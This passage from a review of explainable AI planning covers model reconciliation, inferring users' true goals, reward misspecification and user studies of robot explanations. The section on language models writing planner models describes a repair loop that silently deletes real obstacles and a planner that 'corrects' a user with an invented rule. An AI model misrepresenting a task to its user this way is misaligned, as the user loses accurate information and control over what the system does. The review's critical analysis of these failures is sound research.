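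She might also give up part of what she asked for. In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) call an explanation "actionable" if it tells people how to get a different outcome. In their example, a program can't reroute some traffic in a telecommunications network without sending it through too many intermediate points. The program could list the conflicting requirements and suggest allowing a longer path. Göbelbecker and colleagues don't count dropping a goal as an excuse, but a user may find a suggestion to drop one more useful than hearing about a locked door. Only someone with authority over a requirement should agree to relax or drop it. The technician may be free to let the robot arrive late, but probably not to send it across the cleaners' wet floor.

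### Goals that rest on false beliefs

A planner can give the user authority over goals without taking her words literally. The user who asked for tea wanted the good leaves but didn't mention them, and she pictured the robot fetching them by a ladder it can't climb. The robot therefore can't rely on her stated goal or follow the plan she has in mind.

Mechergui and Sreedharan use that impossible plan as evidence about what she wants. The user states a goal, $G^H$, and describes a plan that she thinks will achieve everything she wants. The robot works out where this plan would lead in her model, not its own. Call the resulting state $S$. Her true goal, $G^*$, then lies somewhere between what she said and what she pictured:

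$$G^H \subseteq G^* \subseteq S.$$

If the robot can achieve everything in $S$ another way, it does so without asking her anything. Otherwise it asks her about one fluent at a time. It stops when it can achieve everything she hasn't ruled out, or when she insists on something it can't do.

In the tea example, $S$ includes good leaves in the tea, but also the fact that the robot used a ladder. The robot has to find out which of these she cares about. To choose its questions, it estimates how well each fluent would account for the effort in her plan. The probability that a fluent $f$ is part of her goal is proportional to

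$$e^{-\beta\,|C(\pi^H) - C(\hat\pi_f)|},$$

where $\pi^H$ is the plan she described, $\hat\pi_f$ is the lowest-cost plan in her model for the stated goal plus $f$, and $\beta$ sets how efficient the robot assumes she is. Nobody fetches a ladder just to make tea. The plan makes sense if she wants the good leaves, or if for some reason she wants the robot to use the ladder, so both fluents get the highest probability. Once she says that the ladder doesn't matter, the robot can get the good leaves in its own way. Over ten runs it asked an average of 4.2 questions out of a possible eight.

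Mechergui and Sreedharan also tried the method on 25 benchmark problems, in which they hid part of the goal from the robot and gave a simulated user a faulty model. In 13 problems the robot didn't need to ask any questions, because it could achieve everything the user had pictured. In the other 12 it asked about 63% of the questions it could have asked. Much of the benefit therefore comes from simulating the user's plan rather than from choosing questions well. The researchers didn't compare their order of questions with a random one. In one Rover problem the robot asked 29 questions on average, which might be more than a person would answer. The method also needs an accurate model of the user's beliefs and a user who can describe a plan in full.

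Instead of a goal, many systems use a reward function, which assigns a number to each action the robot might take in each state. The robot then looks for a policy, a rule for what to do in every state, that earns the highest expected total. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, argue that a user who wants certain results chooses a reward function by imagining how the robot will respond to it. They express those results as limits on $x^\pi(s)$, how often the robot visits state $s$ under policy $\pi$. "Never go there" becomes $x^\pi(s) = 0$, and "get there" becomes $x^\pi(s) > 0$. A reward function is misspecified if it produces the right results in the user's model, but at least one of the best policies in the robot's model does not produce them.

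Sometimes no reward function can satisfy both models. The proof uses a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and one to an unsafe state, and a user who has mixed them up. Any reward that works in her model favours the switch she thinks is safe, but that switch sends the real robot to the unsafe state. She would expect a reward that sends the real robot to the safe state to send it to the unsafe one.

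The proof depends on the researchers' choice to attach each reward to an action taken in a state. The robot takes no actions after it reaches either end state, so the user can reward only pressing a switch. If she could reward arriving in the safe state, a single reward would work in both models. The theorem is still a good reason to ask people what outcome they want rather than which steps to encourage, but it doesn't show that a better reward function usually can't help confused users.

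The dock robot illustrates their method for recovering the user's expectations. Suppose the technician rewards the robot for reaching the lab and penalises each move. She knows the building's staff don't want robots in the canteen at lunchtime, but she doesn't mention it because she expects the robot to go through the atrium. The atrium is blocked, so a robot that only maximised her reward would drive through the canteen at lunchtime.

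The method starts from the best policies in her model, which all visit the atrium and the lab and avoid the canteen and the mail room. The robot treats the places they all visit as possible goals, and the places none of them visit as possibly forbidden. It then looks for a route in its own model that visits every possible goal and avoids every possibly forbidden place. There isn't one, so it asks about the places that cause the conflict, namely whether it needs to visit the atrium and whether it must avoid the canteen and the mail room. When she confirms that the canteen is forbidden, the robot can report that it has no acceptable route.

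Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this on five kinds of grid world, including mazes and rooms with puddles. The robot asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the grid. On the largest grid, which had 144 squares, it asked about 4.4 questions and took less than four minutes. They compared their method with a simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as evidence about a single true reward. The simplified version violated between 0.9 and 6 of the user's expectations on average, while their method is guaranteed to violate none.

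The comparison is lopsided because the simplified version couldn't ask questions. The guarantee also depends on the robot having the right model of the user. If the robot wrongly assumed she expected it to go through the canteen, it would have no reason to ask about lunch.

### When a language model writes the planner's model

Increasingly, language models write the planner's model. A user describes the task in ordinary language, a language model translates the description into PDDL, and a conventional planner finds the plan. *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) surveys about 80 papers on this approach. It could make planners easier to adopt, since most users lack the expertise to write a model. It also affects how much users should trust the planner's model when it disagrees with their own. A user has reason to believe a corridor is blocked if the robot ran into the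 rubble, but has no such reason to believe a badge rule that a language model added because it seemed likely.

How much the language model has to make up depends on how explicit the description is. Given explicit descriptions, one system in the survey translated tasks from several standard domains almost perfectly, even with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old. Other systems accept a short description and have the language model supply the rest from general knowledge. This helps users who may not know which details a planner needs, but it adds assumptions to the planner's model that they have never seen.

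Model reconciliation is risky here. Suppose the technician's description doesn't mention badges, and the language model adds a rule that the robot needs one to enter the atrium. When the robot takes route B and she asks why, the planner finds the difference between the two models and "corrects" her with a rule that doesn't exist. The method works as designed, but it treats the planner's model as correct, even though that model was supposed to record what she knows.

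Checking that the planner can find a plan won't catch all such errors. Tantakoun and colleagues report that systems can produce files that a planner can read and solve, but that it remains uncertain whether the files match what people want. In one benchmark, some valid PDDL described a different task from the one in the text. A missing precondition is especially easy to overlook, because leaving one out never makes a solvable task unsolvable. If a language model omits the rule that people can't walk through locked doors, the planner will still return a plan, but a shorter one.

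Errors that make a task unsolvable are easier to notice but can lead to bad repairs. One system in the survey sends the planner's error message back to the language model repeatedly until the planner finds a plan. This may restore a fact the language model left out, or it may delete a real obstacle from the task description. In effect, the system adopts the language model's excuse without the user's approval.

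Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, measured how often language models of the time proposed sensible repairs. They deleted facts from the starting states of solvable tasks in five domains, and decided in advance which repairs would be reasonable. In a travel task, for example, a reasonable repair could start a bus service only between neighbouring cities. In a cleaning robot's task, it could remove chairs from the robot's path, but not walls.

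| GPT-4 working alone | Repairs that worked | Of those, reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Make an unsolvable task solvable | 399 of 564 | 136 |
| Make a given plan possible | 493 of 563 | 264 |

So about two-thirds of the working repairs to unsolvable tasks were of a kind the researchers considered unrealistic. They also tested a combined method, in which a conventional search found repairs guaranteed to work and GPT-4 picked the most reasonable. Caglar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did better alone, but their figures don't fully support this. For unsolvable tasks, the combined method's results for the five domains add up to 464 working repairs, although the paper gives the total as 198. GPT-4 alone produced 399 working repairs, but it still produced more reasonable repairs than the combined method.

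These results are dated, since GPT-4 is several generations old. So is a 2024 finding in the survey that language models corrected PDDL's grammar well but its meaning less reliably. Newer models very likely do better at both. A better model can also make better guesses about which repair is realistic, such as moving a chair rather than a wall. But if the file lists the atrium as blocked and the technician remembers it as clear, neither the file nor her description can show which is right. The system has to send the robot to look, or ask someone who has just walked through.

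## What experiments with people have found

Most tests of the methods described so far used simulated users, which accept every correction at once and then work out the best plan without error. These tests show whether a program can find an explanation, but little about whether a person would understand it. The main evidence on people comes from two studies that Chakraborti and colleagues published in 2019, one with people giving explanations and one with people receiving them. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* still relied on this research in 2026 when it called model reconciliation "natural and effective" for explaining classical plans.

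Both studies use the search-and-rescue setting, in which the robot has an accurate map and its human teammate has an outdated one. The researchers chose this task partly because people can judge a route on a map without training. They thought experts should evaluate tasks such as delivery planning.

### Explaining a route to a teammate

In the first study, participants played the robot. For each of 12 plans, they saw the true map, with the route drawn on it, next to their teammate's outdated map. They had to convince the teammate that the route was correct and optimal by marking changes on the outdated map, and could add written comments. The researchers recruited students through a department e-mail and paid them $10 each. They excluded five who had misunderstood the instructions, which left 22. They had also told ten of these 22 to use as little information as possible.

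The 12 people without that instruction mostly marked every difference between the maps. The 10 who had it mostly gave minimally complete explanations. Chakraborti and colleagues had expected people to leave out irrelevant details even when free to choose, but they report that this prediction failed. They suggest that people marked everything because there were few differences and no time limit. Marking everything is also less work, because the explainer only has to compare the two maps, while finding the smallest sufficient set requires comparing routes on several versions of the map.

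The researchers asked the ten people in the other group to make the plan correct and optimal on the teammate's map with as few corrections as possible, which by definition produces a minimally complete explanation. Their success shows that people can find such explanations by hand on a small map, but not that they would choose to. Few people gave plan patch explanations, which cover only the actions in the plan. The researchers count this as a preference for complete explanations, but everyone had instructions to show that the plan was optimal, which a plan patch may fail to do.

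Afterwards, most people in the first group agreed that map corrections were necessary to explain their plans, but they were less sure that corrections were sufficient. The second group showed the same pattern with less confidence overall. The paper's summary of results goes further, reporting that participants considered corrections both necessary and sufficient. The answers about necessity are hard to interpret because the researchers had shown all participants how to annotate a map before the task. The researchers acknowledge this priming and say they wanted to compare kinds of correction, assuming that explanations start from differences between the models.

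The written comments are better evidence of what people do unprompted. Some participants compared the route's cost with that of other routes, and some explained why a particular alternative was worse. A teammate who gets a list of map corrections has to make these comparisons without help, which may be why people doubted that corrections were enough.

### Judging a robot's route

In the second study, 27 participants aged 19 to 31 played the commander. For each of the same 12 maps, they saw the robot's route drawn on a map they knew might be out of date, and had to decide whether the route was optimal or merely workable. They could first ask for an explanation, which appeared as corrections to their map, or skip to the next route.

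| What the player did | Points |
|---|---|
| Judged the route correctly | +50 |
| Judged it wrongly | −20 |
| Asked for an explanation | −5 |
| Skipped the map | 0 |
| Accepted a route the robot couldn't follow | −400 |

The game had no impossible routes. The researchers announced the last penalty only to discourage guessing. Everyone received $10, plus a bonus of up to $10 based on their score.

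On six of the maps, every player got the robot's optimal route. On the other six, some players got the route that was optimal on their own map, or a compromise between the two. Players who asked about the robot's optimal route received one of three explanations at random: every difference, a minimally complete explanation, or a plan patch. On five of the maps, the plan patch showed only that the route was possible, so the correct answer for players who received it was "workable".

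Chakraborti and colleagues report that people who asked for an explanation were "overwhelmingly" able to judge the route correctly. However, "optimal" was usually the right answer. If the three kinds of explanation were equally common, a player who ignored their content and always answered "optimal" would have been right about 86% of the time. That player would have been wrong on every plan patch for those five maps, so these cases are a better test, though they would make up only about one in seven. The researchers say that people chose correctly in these cases too, which is the study's best sign that players understood what the corrections implied.

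The analysis also excludes everyone who judged a route without asking for an explanation. Those who asked may have been more careful players, and there was no comparison group without explanations, so the study can't show how much the corrections improved anyone's judgement. In the final questionnaire, most participants agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased.

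### When people asked for an explanation

Under the formal definition, a user needs an explanation exactly when the plan is not optimal in her model. In the game, people asked for one about 60% of the time when the route was not optimal on their map, and about a third of the time when it was. The definition correctly predicts when people will ask more often, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular person will ask about a particular plan.

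Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the unnecessary questions partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the mental effort of finding the best route. The scoring rewarded caution more strongly than the small price of an explanation suggests. A player who is right with probability $p$ can expect

$$50p - 20(1 - p) = 70p - 20$$

points for answering straight away, and 45 for asking first if the explanation settles the matter. Asking is therefore worthwhile unless she is more than about 93% sure. Someone who asked on every map and always answered correctly would score 12 × 45 = 540 points, which was exactly enough for the full bonus.

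A perfectly rational player might well ask about a route that looks optimal on her map, because she knows the map may be wrong. A classical planning model of her beliefs can't represent this doubt.

When a route looked worse than necessary, people didn't ask about it 40% of the time. This is harder to reconcile with perfect reasoning, given how little they lost by asking. Chakraborti and colleagues think the most likely reason is people's limited ability to work out such things, and they found no sign that people asked less as the game went on. Some players probably didn't notice the shorter route. Others may have noticed it and assumed that the robot had a good reason to avoid it, or may have trusted their own map and marked the robot's route as suboptimal. Model reconciliation is meant to correct the kind of false belief held by a player who trusts her own map, but a planner that waits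 for questions won't correct it.

The cost margin suggested for users who don't plan perfectly could explain some of the missing questions, but not the unnecessary ones, because a margin only makes users easier to satisfy.

These percentages are also less precise than they seem. In a 2018 version of the paper, Chakraborti and colleagues list 40 cases in which the route was optimal on the player's map, so a third of them is only about 13 requests. They also list 382 cases that needed an explanation and 25 compromises, for a total of 447, but 27 people judging 12 maps each could have produced at most 324. The 2019 version omits these counts.

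The 2018 version also reports that players seemed to fall into two groups, one that asked about most unexpected routes and one that asked about few. The researchers suggest that a planner should learn from each user how to balance explaining against conforming. With 27 players, the two groups could be due to chance, but the averages may still describe few individuals well.

### Reasoning with the right model

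In the map game, false beliefs and faulty reasoning are hard to separate. Krarup, Coles and colleagues separated them in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026) by giving everyone a full description of the task. They showed 20 people the best plan for each of four tasks, then added a restriction that made the plan worse or left no possible plan, and asked people to explain why. In one task, a driver has to deliver meat and cereals, and people had to explain why this takes longer with an unrefrigerated truck. The meat would spoil after 21 minutes, so the driver has to go to the butcher first, by a longer route.

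With two questions per task, the study produced 160 explanations. Of these, 123 gave a reason, and the other 37 only described how the two plans differed. The researchers checked each reason by removing the fact it referred to from the planner's model and solving the task again with and without the restriction. If the two plans were then equally good, the reason fully explained the difference.

| Effect of removing the fact | Reasons |
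|---|---|
| The difference disappeared | 159 |
| The difference shrank | 58 |
| Nothing changed | 48 |

Nearly a fifth of the reasons people gave were irrelevant, although they had all the information they needed. Many of these reasons came from a task about a satellite that had to use a second instrument. People blamed the time it takes to switch on and calibrate the instrument, but the satellite can do this while doing other things. Users are likely to make similar mistakes even when a planner gives them only correct premises.

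People were also more selective in this study than in the first map study. Of the 151 explanations with an identifiable reason, 71 had only one. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because nobody in this one had to correct a teammate. Still, people are probably less willing to tell someone everything when there is more to tell, and reciting a whole task description takes much longer than marking a few piles of rubble.

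### Which correction to give

*Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation* (Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) compared kinds of correction that the basic theory treats as equivalent and found that users preferred explanations about the effects of actions, as mentioned earlier.

Suppose the dock robot's technician thinks that the robot can unlock the atrium door by swiping its pass, and that the atrium is clear. Both beliefs are wrong, and correcting either would be enough to explain why the robot went through the canteen. The planner could say that swiping the pass doesn't unlock the door, or that the atrium is blocked. The result supports giving the first correction, because it concerns an action's effect. A designer could make the planner prefer corrections about effects by giving them a lower weight.

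The study is a brief report, and the explanation people prefer may not be the one that helps them understand most. The technician might prefer to hear about the pass but make better predictions after hearing about the blockage. In the 2026 study by Krarup and colleagues, people's reasons most often concerned preconditions (114) and the time actions take (101). This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Krarup and colleagues had no category for effects in their coding scheme.

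### When to give it

The formal definition also assumes that the user receives every correction before the plan begins. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) instead split explanations into parts and gave each part just before the user needed it. Their program finds the first action that the user wouldn't expect, gives her enough corrections to make her expect it, and repeats this as the plan goes on.

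They tried three versions. In the strictest, the plan the user expects must match everything the robot has done so far, so a later correction can't make an earlier action look wrong. A looser version applies only to what comes next, on the assumption that a busy person won't reconsider the past. The third allows for ties, so the robot gives no correction as long as one of the user's optimal plans begins the way its own does.

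Participants supervised a simulated Mars rover and judged whether each of its 30 actions was questionable. The researchers had inserted two random actions that participants ought to question. They had also left some rules out of the instructions, such as the rover's storage limits and the need to calibrate its camera. The models therefore differed about actions, unlike in the map studies. The task also included three spatial puzzles to keep people busy. The researchers recruited 150 people online, 30 for each condition, and used the answers of 94.

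| When people received the corrections | People | Accuracy | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 19 | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| In random parts, spread evenly over the plan | 19 | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| As needed, matching all actions so far | 20 | 85.8% | 5.3 |
| As needed, matching the next action | 18 | 85.2% | 5.3 |
| As needed, allowing for ties | 18 | 87.2% | 4.9 |

People did better when they received corrections as they needed them than when they received the whole explanation at the start. The improvement came from the timing, because splitting the explanation up at random was worse than giving it all at the start. The strictest timed version gave six corrections and the explanation at the start contained five, so people didn't do better just because they had less to take in. People who received corrections as they needed them also reported a lower workload on a standard NASA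 questionnaire. The three timed versions did not differ significantly from one another.

Zakershahrak and colleagues interpret the smaller number of questions as a sign of greater trust. That would be a bad result if people had also stopped noticing the faulty actions. The researchers excluded anyone who failed to identify these actions, and the exclusions were about equal across the conditions, with 11 people in each of the first two groups and 10, 12 and 12 in the others. Well-timed explanations therefore don't seem to have made people careless, although more than a third of all participants failed this check.

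The order of corrections may matter too. As in the Fetch example, one true correction can make a plan look impossible until the user receives another. In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020) tried to learn from people which order is easiest to follow.

In the first task, people had to guide a trapped office worker out of a building after an earthquake by describing one change at a time, such as a fire behind a door. From 66 responses, a program learned how strongly various features of these corrections influenced the order in which people gave them. It then predicted the order in 23 of 27 further responses. In a second task, an escape from a damaged nuclear plant, the most influential features measured how much each correction changed the listener's best plan. In one test case, the order the program chose changed that plan gradually, while other orders made it swing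 back and forth.

New participants then had to find the way out of the plant as they learned, one at a time, which places were dangerous.

| Order of the corrections | Found the right route | Workload (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from people | 26 of 27 | 41.9 |
| Random | 41 of 48 | 52.5 |
| By distance from the start | 8 of 12 | 58.4 |

The difference in workload was statistically significant, but the evidence that the learned order helped people find the right route is weaker. If the learned order were no better than a random one, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 14% of the time. The researchers also excluded 76 of their 163 recruits for failing a check question or taking more than four minutes. If one order made more people run out of time, the exclusions hide some of that effect and leave the groups no longer comparable.

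### More trust, but not always better choices

Unlike the map studies, *Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025) included a group that received no explanations. The 120 participants, recruited online, helped six robots reach a flag. Each robot recommended a path, and participants could accept it or choose another. The researchers had arranged the obstacles and the robots' limitations so that the recommended path always led past advertisements.

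A third of the participants received no explanation. Another third heard that the robot's path was among the shortest and heard about its limitations, such as being too wide for a narrow passage. The rest heard all of this and also that the designer wanted the robot to pass the advertisements and had set things up accordingly.

On three of the six maps, the robot could not take one of the paths. People given no explanation chose that path 45.8% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people told about the robot's limitations. This is more direct evidence than the map game that correcting someone's beliefs about a robot helps them avoid mistakes. Some of the improvement may have come from the assurance that the recommended path was short.

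On those three maps, people who were told the designer's aim made choices that were both safe and free of advertisements only 9.2% of the time, compared with 35% for people who heard only about the robot. When there were just two paths, both possible, the figures were 18.3% and 55.8%. Caglar and colleagues had expected the information about the designer to help people avoid the advertisements, which took a few seconds each and earned them no extra pay. People who knew the designer's aim also reported the most trust in both the robot and the designer.

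These choices weren't necessarily mistakes, because the official task was to get the robot to the flag safely and some people thought they were supposed to help the designer. One wrote that avoiding the advertisements might mean "failing the brief". The researchers conclude that losing a few seconds mattered too little to make people resist. Even so, people's trust increased while they made choices that helped the designer more and themselves less. The increase in trust during the map game is therefore weak evidence that the corrections there helped people.

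### Which disagreements people have faced

The map studies had small samples of young adults, none of whom was responsible for a real rescue. The participants' false beliefs were also unusual because they came from maps the researchers had supplied. The researchers therefore knew exactly what each map contained, and in the second study they warned players that it might be wrong. People have little reason to defend a map they have just been given. A commander who inspected the building herself last week may be less willing to accept a correction, and the planner could only estimate what she believes. Chakraborti and colleagues deliberately left estimated models out of their studies. Besch and colleagues do infer users' beliefs but have not yet run a user study.

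In experiments, people have faced disagreements about states more often than disagreements about goals, actions or costs. In the map studies and the nuclear plant task, the only disagreements were about which places were blocked or dangerous. In 2024, Sreedharan and colleagues again used a search-and-rescue task to study plans that balance explaining against conforming, and reported that the results supported the approach. The rover study, with its missing rules, and the box-pushing puzzle involved disagreements about actions. Players of the puzzle did better when they saw the missing precondition in words.

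Researchers have studied disagreements about costs much less. For some of the robots in the advertisement study, turning one way may have had a higher cost than turning the other, but the published results combine all the robots. The block-tower study also involved a difference about costs, but the robot changed its plan to suit the viewers instead of correcting them.

None of these experiments isolates a mistaken belief about the planner's own goal. The methods for working out what a user really wants have been tested only with simulated users. The advertisement study comes closest, because its designer had a hidden aim, and some people who learned of it started working towards it. Others might oppose such an aim. A technician who is told that the atrium is blocked, and believes it, has little left to argue about. If she is told that the robot came by way of the mail room because it had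 an errand there, she may believe this and agree that the route was the best one for both jobs, but still object that her delivery should have come first.
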